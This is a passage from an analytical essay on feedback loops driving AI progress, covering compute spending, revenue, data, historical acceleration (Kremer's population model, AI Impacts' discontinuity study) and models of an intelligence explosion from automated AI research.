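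These growth rates are roughly consistent. If spending doubles each year and performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent, the computing power companies buy each year triples, which is close to the growth rate of the chip stock. Training compute has grown faster than the chip stock, but that cannot continue forever, since a training run cannot use more chips than exist.

The strength of the loop is much harder to establish than the amount of money involved. Frontier companies' computing power grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, which 80,000 Hours takes as a sign that doubling compute more than doubles revenue. (Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth lower, at about threefold a year, except at Anthropic.) But algorithms improved over the same period, and customers learned to use the products, so compute did not produce all of the extra revenue. The same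 is true of Anthropic, whose revenue rose 14-fold in the first half of 2026 while its computing costs rose less than fourfold.

The gain depends on how much a 1 per cent improvement in a model adds to its developer's budget, with other things equal. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the elasticities that still need measuring. In their model, the money loop could sustain acceleration without improving algorithms, by paying for more training compute, if capability raised revenue enough and compute raised capability enough.

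#### Revenue and expectations

Much of the money is a bet on future revenue. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that outside investment, not current revenue, pays for most of what AI laboratories spend. This was true of Anthropic in 2025, when it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so revenue covered at most 37 per cent of operating costs (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). But in the first half of 2026, the operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and revenue covered 96 per cent of operating costs. Operations also generated $3.9 billion in cash over those six months, after using up $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

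Customers now pay for most of Anthropic's current operations, but its future capacity still depends on expectations of growth. According to Hindustan Times, the company has committed since the end of 2025 to spending $417 billion on computing and infrastructure, under agreements that last from one to twenty years. That is more than 25 times its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Amodei has said that misjudging the growth of demand by a single year could bankrupt the company. Moran reports that the share sale raised $81.3 billion, less than a fifth of those commitments.

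The data-centre owners have more cash, but little of it is evidence that AI pays for itself. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four and finds that the five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in one quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. All except Microsoft had to use reserves or raise money. Even the cash from operations comes largely from advertising, online shops and older software. Search income that Alphabet spends on AI chips is an outside input to AI progress, unless AI brought it in. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which is only part of all AI revenue, was about a fifteenth of what the four companies spent on data centres and other fixed assets.

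Some of the money also goes from suppliers to AI companies and back. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. If a supplier funds its own customer, the customer's orders partly reflect the supplier's confidence, so they are weaker evidence of what users will pay.

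Investors' money can still be part of the loop, because a new model that impresses investors can help pay for its successor before it has earned anything. But investors would have provided some of the money anyway, because they believed in AI in general or feared missing out. Separating the two would require data on how a company's cost of raising money changes when its models improve. Cunningham and colleagues ask for this kind of data. Without it, we don't know what share of recent compute growth counts as feedback.

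#### Delays and limits

Sales can rise within months of a better model's release. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by about 45 per cent in the third. Adding capacity takes longer. Some of the chips Anthropic expects to pay for will arrive only between 2028 and 2031, and Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity. A full round of the money loop therefore takes from about a year to several years. Investors can shorten the round by paying before the revenue arrives, but they risk it never arriving.

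Cash is the nearest limit. The four companies' capital spending nearly doubled in a year while the cash from their operations grew by 24 per cent, and the two amounts are now almost equal. To keep increasing spending at this pace, the companies would have to borrow or sell new shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It adds that Bank of America expects capital spending of up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow would cover. Investors have become wary. In a November survey cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre owners to announce a spending cut within six months.

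Customers seem less worried so far. None of the 180 senior technology executives whom PYMNTS surveyed in the summer of 2026 planned to cut their company's AI budget. But demand could still level off, as it did for electric lighting, which 80,000 Hours gives as an example of a very useful technology that people don't keep buying more and more of. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

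### Data

Models learn from data and help to produce it. Some of the data comes from users, whose requests and corrections show which answers worked, and a more capable model attracts more users with harder tasks. Companies also spend revenue and investment on experts who write worked problems and grade answers, so this source of data is part of the money loop. A model can also generate many solutions to a problem, and developers can train the next model on those that pass a check.

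Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) describe a wider version of the loop, which Cunningham and colleagues build into their own model. AI raises economic output, the additional activity generates more data, and the data improves AI. This loop is strong only if the new data teaches models something. AI-written code on sites such as GitHub adds to the supply, but a model learns little from its own unfiltered output. The useful information comes from checking that output, for example with a test that shows whether a program works. The loop is therefore likely to be strongest in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and weak in fields where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

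Data may have contributed more to progress than the usual accounts suggest. Researchers typically estimate algorithmic efficiency as the improvement that extra compute does not explain, so the estimate includes gains from better data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. If he is right, part of the measured return to research is due to the data loop, and an AI that only found better algorithms would speed up progress less than that return suggests.

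Ho and colleagues (2024) are less worried about data shortages. They argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as having more data, so a limited supply need not stop models from improving. The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing what companies spend on data, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of that spending. They suspect that better filtering of pretraining text gives a one-time boost, while developers can keep expanding the data for later training stages and automate some of the work. AI could help by designing practice tasks for models to train on.

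As with software, a round of the data loop takes months if it needs a new pretraining run and less time if it doesn't. This makes it faster than the loops that depend on factories and construction.

### Knowledge

New methods build on old ones. Reasoning models, for example, required language models that could already write out a solution step by step. In this way, known algorithms directly help people find new ones, even when AI does none of the research.

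The effect has not been strong enough to sustain growth by itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing technology is well below 1. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that this loop is too weak to sustain growth without other loops. Growth in these fields has depended on ever more research effort. The evidence covers more industries and longer periods than the evidence for the other loops, but economists infer the elasticity from growth rates and cannot directly observe one discovery causing the next.

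The knowledge loop has no fixed generation time. A colleague may use an idea the same afternoon, but a method that helps only very large models can't be used until someone can afford to train one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until companies had more compute, so the knowledge loop would stall whenever the money loop did. But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If the stock of chips had been fixed, they might have looked for different methods.

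### Is research by AI a new loop?

Automated tools have long helped improve computing, so AI research tools might simply extend these loops. Three older tools show what would have to be different for AI to create a much stronger one.

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run, and a better compiler makes programs faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, its developers can use it to compile itself. If it makes programs 10 per cent faster, it will then run 10 per cent faster too. But it still produces the same instructions, only sooner. This saves the developers some waiting time, but otherwise the loop ends after one round.

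Chip-design software benefits from each new generation of computers, so the feedback continues. But the software does only part of the design work, and the chips must be manufactured in each round. Better AI could do more of the design work, which would strengthen the hardware loop, but each round would still have to wait for manufacturing.

Automated architecture search comes closest to AI research done by AI. A program proposes designs for a neural network, trains each one briefly and keeps the best, a job that researchers used to do by hand. But the result was typically a better network for a task such as recognising images, which could not itself design networks. The next search began with the same search program as before, so automating the work created almost no feedback.

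A general-purpose language model is a product of AI research that can also carry out AI research. A single improvement to the model may help with many stages of the next round of research. Older tools lacked this connection, which is the best reason to treat the software loop as new. The loop is otherwise familiar, since it adds AI labour to the human labour that already builds on existing knowledge and uses chips funded by the money loop.

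AI labour could also strengthen the older loops. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and higher output pays for further research. The result depends on the combined strength of the technological and economic loops, so it is not an estimate of what the software loop would do alone.

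The table gives the four existing loops, before any large contribution from AI researchers.

| Loop | Edges | Generation time | Main limits | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster chips → more powerful design tools → better chip designs → faster chips | Many months, or years if it needs new factories | Manufacturing time, physical experiments and eventually the energy needed for computation | Good on the return to chip research, poor on how much faster computers contribute |
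| Money | Better models → revenue and investment → more chips → better models | About one year to several years | Cash, customer demand and construction | Good on revenue and spending, poor on how much spending responds to better models |
| Data | Better models → more use, paid expert work and checked model output → better training data → better models | Months, or less for later training stages | Tasks with no cheap way to check answers | Poor, with almost no figures for spending or effect |
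| Knowledge | Known methods → new methods → larger stock of known methods | Days to years | Easy discoveries run out, and some methods need more compute | Fair, with long records from other industries but only indirect estimates for AI |

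## How often positive feedback has taken over in the past

AI Impacts objects that feedback loops very rarely take over. Supporting that claim requires a count of past cases, and the closest thing to one is the group's own study of sudden jumps in technology.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers about 21 areas of technology, from pyramids and warships to chess programs. The researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from outsiders. They found 38 measures of progress with usable historical data, such as the tonnage of the largest warships. For each new data point, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how much earlier the new value had arrived than the trend predicted.

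The researchers expressed the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year until it reached 600, then rose to 800 over the next five years. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

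They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

- the Pyramid of Djoser;
- the steamship Great Eastern;
- the first and second working telegraph cables across the Atlantic;
- the first non-stop flight across it;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War;
- nuclear weapons;
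- intercontinental missiles;
- a material that superconducts at an unusually high temperature.

Twelve of the 38 measures had at least one large, robust jump. That share is a loose upper bound for similar technologies because the researchers were looking for jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) says the sample is probably skewed heavily towards large ones. Even so, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps are more common than she had thought. The finished study has 15 events with robust jumps of more than ten years, up from about five when AI Impacts described this skew.

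Grace gives various explanations for the large jumps, but none involves a technology that helped to improve itself. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it in 1919. That plane was about four times as fast as the best liner. The Paris Gun may have shot so high because its builders wanted to frighten Parisians and cared little about accuracy.

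### How gradual acceleration escapes the count

Feedback usually makes each step only slightly faster than the last. Suppose something grows by 2 per cent in the first year, and feedback raises the growth rate by a tenth each year, to 2.2 per cent, 2.42 per cent and so on. After 40 years it is growing by about 90 per cent a year. But each new value arrives only about a tenth of a year earlier than in a forecast based on the previous year's growth rate. It arrives less than two years earlier than in a forecast based on the average rate of the previous 25 years, so the study's method would not record a jump.

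The same acceleration can count as many jumps or none, depending on the trend it is compared with. Between 1637 and 1876, the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps in tonnage and six in weight relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical asymptote. Using the hyperbola also cuts the Great Eastern's lead over the trend from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the Great Eastern. Grace does not know why ship sizes followed this curve, so they are not evidence of a feedback loop.

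Lasting changes in the growth rate are closer to what feedback would produce. At a quick look, Grace found a relatively sharp change of this kind in 15 of the 38 measures. For example, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press. But a new method can speed up progress without any feedback. The study measures how often technology surprises people, so it can't confirm or refute the claim that feedback loops very rarely take over.

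### Loops that stay small and loops that spread

Everyday examples support the objection. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, yet teaching does not improve faster and faster, possibly because little of a teacher's skill passes on, so any improvement fades within a few generations.

Companies invest profits in research, which lowers their costs and raises their profits. But if research costing $6 million saves $400,000 a year, the company waits 15 years to get its money back, and competitors may copy the improvement in the meantime. Feedback in chip design is also limited, because every round has to wait for the factories.

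Biological evolution is a less clear example, because whether its feedback loop took over depends on the timescale. A fitter species becomes more numerous, and a larger population produces more useful mutations. Evolution also changes how it works, including mutation rates and the way animals choose mates. No species has improved explosively as a result, but the intervals between some major milestones have shortened. Single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old, multicellular life about 1.5 billion, and animals with brains about 500 million.

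Epidemics, forest fires and nuclear chain reactions do take over, at least locally. In a nuclear bomb, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and each round takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. With enough material, the gain exceeds 1, so the reaction grows until the bomb blows itself apart. In all of these loops, the output is what drives the next round, and a stock of fuel is already there. They stop when the fuel runs out or scatters. A teacher's skill, by contrast, is only one of many influences on the next teacher's skill.

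### People and ideas

Human population growth is a much larger example. The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models it as a loop in which technology lets more people live and more people invent more technology. The first of its two assumptions, from Thomas Malthus, is that the available technology limits population. When farming improves, population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance.

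The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An idea costs no more to invent when more people use it, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast. In symbols,

growth rate of technology = g × population

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ s,

where g is research productivity per person and s measures how strongly crowding on a fixed amount of land lowers income. Kremer's generous estimate of s is one third, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Combining the equations gives

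growth rate of population = (g ÷ s) × population.

Whenever the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. The population would therefore become infinite on a definite date, as in Solomonoff's model of AI researchers.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Over 37 periods, the annual population growth rate was 0.524 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. Population size alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the growth rate. The last column of the table applies this relationship to Kremer's population figures.

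| Start of period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.524 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0021% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The population would have taken about 15,000 years to double at the growth rate that followed 10,000 BC, and about 35 years at the rate of the 1960s.

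Population accounts for less of the variation, 62 per cent, when long periods get more weight because their average growth is less noisy. But the slope hardly changes, and three other sets of population estimates also show faster growth at higher populations.

Kremer's second test uses regions that lost contact with each other. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked even fire-making and the boomerang, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120 if technology were unrelated to initial population.

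This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, the model needs a value of g ÷ s about six times the one from the historical data. Even then, it predicts only about a sixth of the density that Kremer gives for the Americas. The regions also differed in land quality.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once. Real populations can grow by only a few per cent a year. When technology improved too fast for population to keep up, income per person rose, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend on children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed, although there were more potential inventors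 than ever.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population. They extended it to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, which Kremer writes was presumably in jest. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Kremer's figures also give a rough loop gain. He assumes that in modern times technology improves by 2 per cent a year while the population of the economies that do most of the research grows by 1 per cent, which implies a return to research of 2. If the return was the same in earlier times, when each 1 per cent improvement in technology supported 3 per cent more people, the loop gain was 2 × 3 = 6.

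That is far above the threshold of 1, yet the loop took thousands of years to transform the world, because each person invents very little and children take a long time to grow up. The high gain also did not last. Once higher incomes stopped leading to larger populations, the second factor fell to zero or below, and the loop gain fell with it, even if research remained as productive as before.

### Steps or a smooth curve

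Economists have looked for the same acceleration in total economic output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, describes two million years of output as three periods of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. In each period, output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new period could begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

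This extrapolation is fragile because three modes give only two transitions from which to predict a third. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The description of growth as a series of modes also differs from Kremer's, because if growth is steady within each mode, no loop was continuously accelerating it, and the rare transitions need some other explanation.

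In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fits a model to economic output since 10,000 BC. The results favour continuous acceleration over exponential growth with occasional steps. As he writes in an article for Open Philanthropy, the economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas early doublings must have taken millennia. As in Kremer's simple model, such a curve normally implies infinite output at a finite date, so it cannot describe growth indefinitely.

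The data for early output are weak, and Roodman himself admits that calling them observations stretches the truth. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, combined Kremer's population figures with income estimates that begin in 1820. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong estimated earlier incomes from a relation between income and population growth that held from roughly 1850 to 1950. DeLong's early output figures are therefore partly derived from population growth, so acceleration in them adds little to Kremer's evidence.

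Angus Maddison's well-known series has a similar problem. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison's population estimates before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, from which Kremer also took most of his figures. In a copy of his paper on the website of the research organisation Equitable Growth, DeLong warns that population estimates can agree without being correct.

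Even if these criticisms are right, population growth probably did accelerate over the long run. In Kremer's data, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1 and by 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. Errors in the early figures would have to be enormous to reverse that order. But the data are too poor to establish that growth followed a hyperbola rather than a series of steps.

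*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces, rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If it starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by the time it reaches 200. For the more distant past, the paper's model suggests that the yearly amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again finds constant amounts across countries and periods. If these findings are right, better technology has not by itself made the next improvement larger, except perhaps around those three dates, and any feedback from one improvement to the next has been far too weak to sustain even exponential growth.

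### Which past cases resemble AI research

The base rate depends on which feedback loops AI research is compared with. If it is like the average loop, its feedback probably won't take over. But if the relevant cases are loops in which progress produces its own scarcest input, the main historical example is human population growth, which changed the world. For most of history, invention was limited by the number of people, and better technology let the population grow. That stopped when birth rates fell, but AI that could do researchers' work would let better technology increase the supply of inventors again.

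A sceptic can object that this is a single case, that it was extremely slow, and that it ended. The slowness is the weakest objection, because much of it came from how long people take to grow up, which does not apply to software.

The way the population loop ended is more relevant to AI. Growth stopped accelerating because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because of hunger, as Malthus had expected. A loop in AI research might also fail at a step that looks secure while growth is speeding up. But the human population grew from about 4 million to 3 billion before its growth rate peaked, so an AI loop could also have large effects before it ends.

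A low base rate can count much less against a feedback loop if the loop has a feature that is common among dominant loops and rare among others. Suppose that one loop in a hundred comes to dominate its surroundings, and that half of the dominant loops produce their own scarcest input, compared with one in fifty of the others. A loop that produces its own scarcest input then has about a 20 per cent chance of becoming dominant, up from 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, because nobody has made the count that would supply real ones.

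Research by AI could be a stronger feedback loop than the hardware or money loop without ever dominating the world, so even a real count of the loops that have become dominant would not settle how it compares with existing ones.

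## Why automating research labour could be different

The main argument for expecting exceptional feedback from AI research is that better technology would again produce more inventors, as it did while human populations grew. The argument has four premises:

1. AI research needs skilled labour, and more of it makes progress faster.
2. The supply of human researchers grows slowly, and better AI does not increase it.
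3. Once an AI system can do a researcher's work, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow.
4. Better algorithms let the same chips do more of that work.

If all four are true, the scarcest input to research becomes one of its products.

### Labour that research can produce

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress depends on research labour, using a thought experiment that reverses automation. If today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, they reason, progress would probably slow dramatically. However, Whitfill and colleagues reproduced the trend up to 2025 with a model in which only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. If that model is right, a company that added researchers without adding chips would gain little.

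A country's supply of researchers grows slowly. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to increase 100-fold, or about 7 per cent a year. The frontier companies have grown their staff two- to threefold a year, but they did it by hiring people from elsewhere, partly with money that earlier models had attracted. Human labour is therefore already part of the money loop, but hiring cannot continue at this pace for long. A company with 5,000 researchers that kept growing 2.5-fold a year would need a million within six years.

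AI researchers could be copied, which would remove this limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computation per task as today's AI. If it needed a thousand times more, the estimate would fall from millions to thousands.

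In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They too expect automated researchers to outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude soon after such systems exist. AI research may also be among the first kinds of work that AI can do in full. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that keep detailed records of their own work.

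Copying alone would speed up progress once but would not keep accelerating it. If the workforce grows from thousands to millions and then stays there, progress speeds up, then slows as discoveries get harder. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore separate the initial speed-up from the question of whether progress keeps accelerating.

Continuing acceleration depends on better algorithms repeatedly enlarging the workforce. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the best image-recognition programs of 2017 needed one-eighteenth as much computing power to run as equally accurate programs from 2012. If those programs had been AI researchers, the same chips could have run 18 times as many. Chan and colleagues calculate that if research were fully automated, efficiency improvements at the current pace would increase the workforce 100-fold within months or years, an expansion that took the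 United States seven decades.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. In Kremer's model of human history, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supported about 3 per cent more people, while a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency gives only 1 per cent more automated researchers. If the returns to research were the same, the AI feedback loop would be about a third as strong per cycle as the population loop, but improvements would lead to more researchers much sooner.

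### When more labour outweighs harder problems

The growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995 shows under what conditions the larger workforce is enough. In the form that Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, its central equation is

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and δ is the productivity of a researcher. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

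growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. It is roughly the percentage increase in discoveries from having 1 per cent more researchers, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by about 30 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

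With a constant number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by a research workforce that grew exponentially. When growth is steady, the extra labour exactly offsets the harder problems, so

λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of labour.

This is the return to research when labour is the only research input. It can be estimated from two growth rates, without knowing λ and β separately.

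Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

If the stock of chips is fixed, A is the only quantity on the right that changes. Each gain in efficiency then raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. In the undivided equation, the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 under the same condition. Ord notes that Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec made this substitution decades ago, for AI that speeds up chip improvement.

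The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. The values of λ and β are invented, and in both cases the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, λ ÷ β | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect of doubled labour on the growth rate | × 1.52 | × 1.32 |
| Effect of harder problems on the growth rate | × 0.76 | × 0.66 |
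| Growth rate after one doubling of efficiency | × 1.15 | × 0.87 |
| Time for the second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| The same ten doublings with a fixed workforce | 47 years | 122 years |

Ten doublings increase efficiency about a thousandfold. In the first case, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In the second, progress slows from the start, but the growing AI workforce still achieves in 20 years what a workforce of constant size would need 122 years to do.

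The first case has an *r* of 1.5 if *r* means λ ÷ β, as it does in Forethought's papers and the one by Chan and colleagues, but an *r* of 1.2 if it means the exponent, as it does in Ord's.

The return to research also doesn't fully determine speed. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, the return would still be 1.5, but the equation would reach infinity in 15 years instead of 7.7, because crowding would weaken the effect of each addition to the workforce, even though ideas would get harder to find more slowly. If λ exceeded β by only 0.01, it would take about 145 years, so growth could look steady for generations even with a return slightly above 1.

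Applying the equation to AI also assumes that the exponents for human research carry over, which they may not. A million copies of one model might think of the same ideas and duplicate more work than a million people would, which would lower λ. But companies could use efficiency gains to run each AI researcher faster instead of running more of them, which would make crowding matter less. The equation also assumes that AI does all of the work and that compute for experiments doesn't limit progress, and both assumptions are open to challenge. Historical estimates of λ ÷ β fall on both sides of 1.

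### More researchers or better ones

In this derivation, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also try to make its successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was a better use of its time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to treating the number of researchers as a substitute for their quality. The benchmark model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. Its own model separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from progress in efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute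 on those tasks).

The objection matters most for AI that falls short of the best human researchers. A company with a million competent AI programmers might still depend on a few people for its important ideas. The objection is weaker if the AI already matches those people, because each copy would then be as capable as a researcher like Radford. Ord describes this second case, in which AI can do research as well as a human.

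Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill measure every kind of software progress in the same unit. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. This measure includes improvements in quality, but it requires a way to convert better researchers into an equivalent number of additional ones. If some discoveries need a level of ability that no number of weaker researchers can replace, no such conversion is possible for those discoveries. Progress would then depend on gains in capability, which are much harder to measure than efficiency.

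### Three loops that AI labour could enter

The argument about labour applies wherever AI could replace the people who now improve an input to AI. Forethought distinguishes three such loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data, the tools around a model and everything else except hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design and research now done by companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows.

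Forethought estimated the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI and robots do all the relevant work. The estimates do not account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles. "Room for improvement" is how far each loop could increase effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

| Loop | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Main delay | Room for improvement |
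|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | About three months to train a new model | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | about 65% | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | about 80% | Years to build a factory | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The software figure is close to 50% because Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the return to research at around 1 or slightly higher.

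For chip technology, they start with computing power per dollar doubling about five times each time all research inputs double. They assume people's thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, which reduces the return on AI labour to 3. This return roughly doubles to 6 because a company can use better chips both to run more AI researchers and to train more capable ones. They lower it to about 4 because easy improvements are running out, and then lower it again because some experts believe current chip technology is near its limits.

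The result is still well above 1, yet the chance is only 65 per cent, so Forethought must consider its central estimate very uncertain. That uncertainty seems right, since the calculation multiplies several rough adjustments and an error in any of them changes the result.

The case for chip production needs less data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so the return starts at 1. If robots also help improve robot technology, the return rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could pull it below 1 because mining would take more work, but Forethought expects innovation to more than make up for this, as it has in the past. The argument depends on robots that can do all the physical work in the chip supply chain, which today's robots are far from able to do.

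The room for software improvement is the least certain entry in the last column. Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 calculations, about 100,000 times as many as a human brain needs to learn. Closing that gap would account for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven are an estimate of how far algorithms could surpass the brain, which Forethought says is very uncertain.

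The software loop, the usual focus, has the shortest delay and AI will probably automate it first, but it is also the least likely to sustain acceleration. Chip production is the most likely to sustain it, but is by far the slowest loop. In all three loops, machines supply the labour, and on Forethought's figures this would strengthen the old hardware loop more than it would strengthen software research.

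The loops could also work together. Forethought gives a 75 per cent chance that software and chip technology combined would sustain acceleration, and a 90 per cent chance that all three loops would. If the loops were independent and acceleration required at least one to sustain it alone, the chances would be 82.5 and 96.5 per cent. Forethought's lower figures fit its view that the loops would tend to be strong or weak together. All of these numbers rest on judgement, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe their text as a rough research note.

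Forethought considers several sequences plausible. In one, feedback from software and chip technology is too weak to speed up progress, even combined. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only as robots build more factories, though it eventually becomes extremely fast. In another, AI rapidly improves software roughly a thousandfold, software progress slows, and hardware later drives a more gradual acceleration.

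### How the loops strengthen one another

Adding up returns works only under certain conditions. The general case needs a model with several research sectors, which Cunningham and colleagues list as a future extension of their own model. The economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published such a model in April 2026. In their innovation network, progress in one sector can make research in others more productive, and AI can automate a different share of tasks in each.

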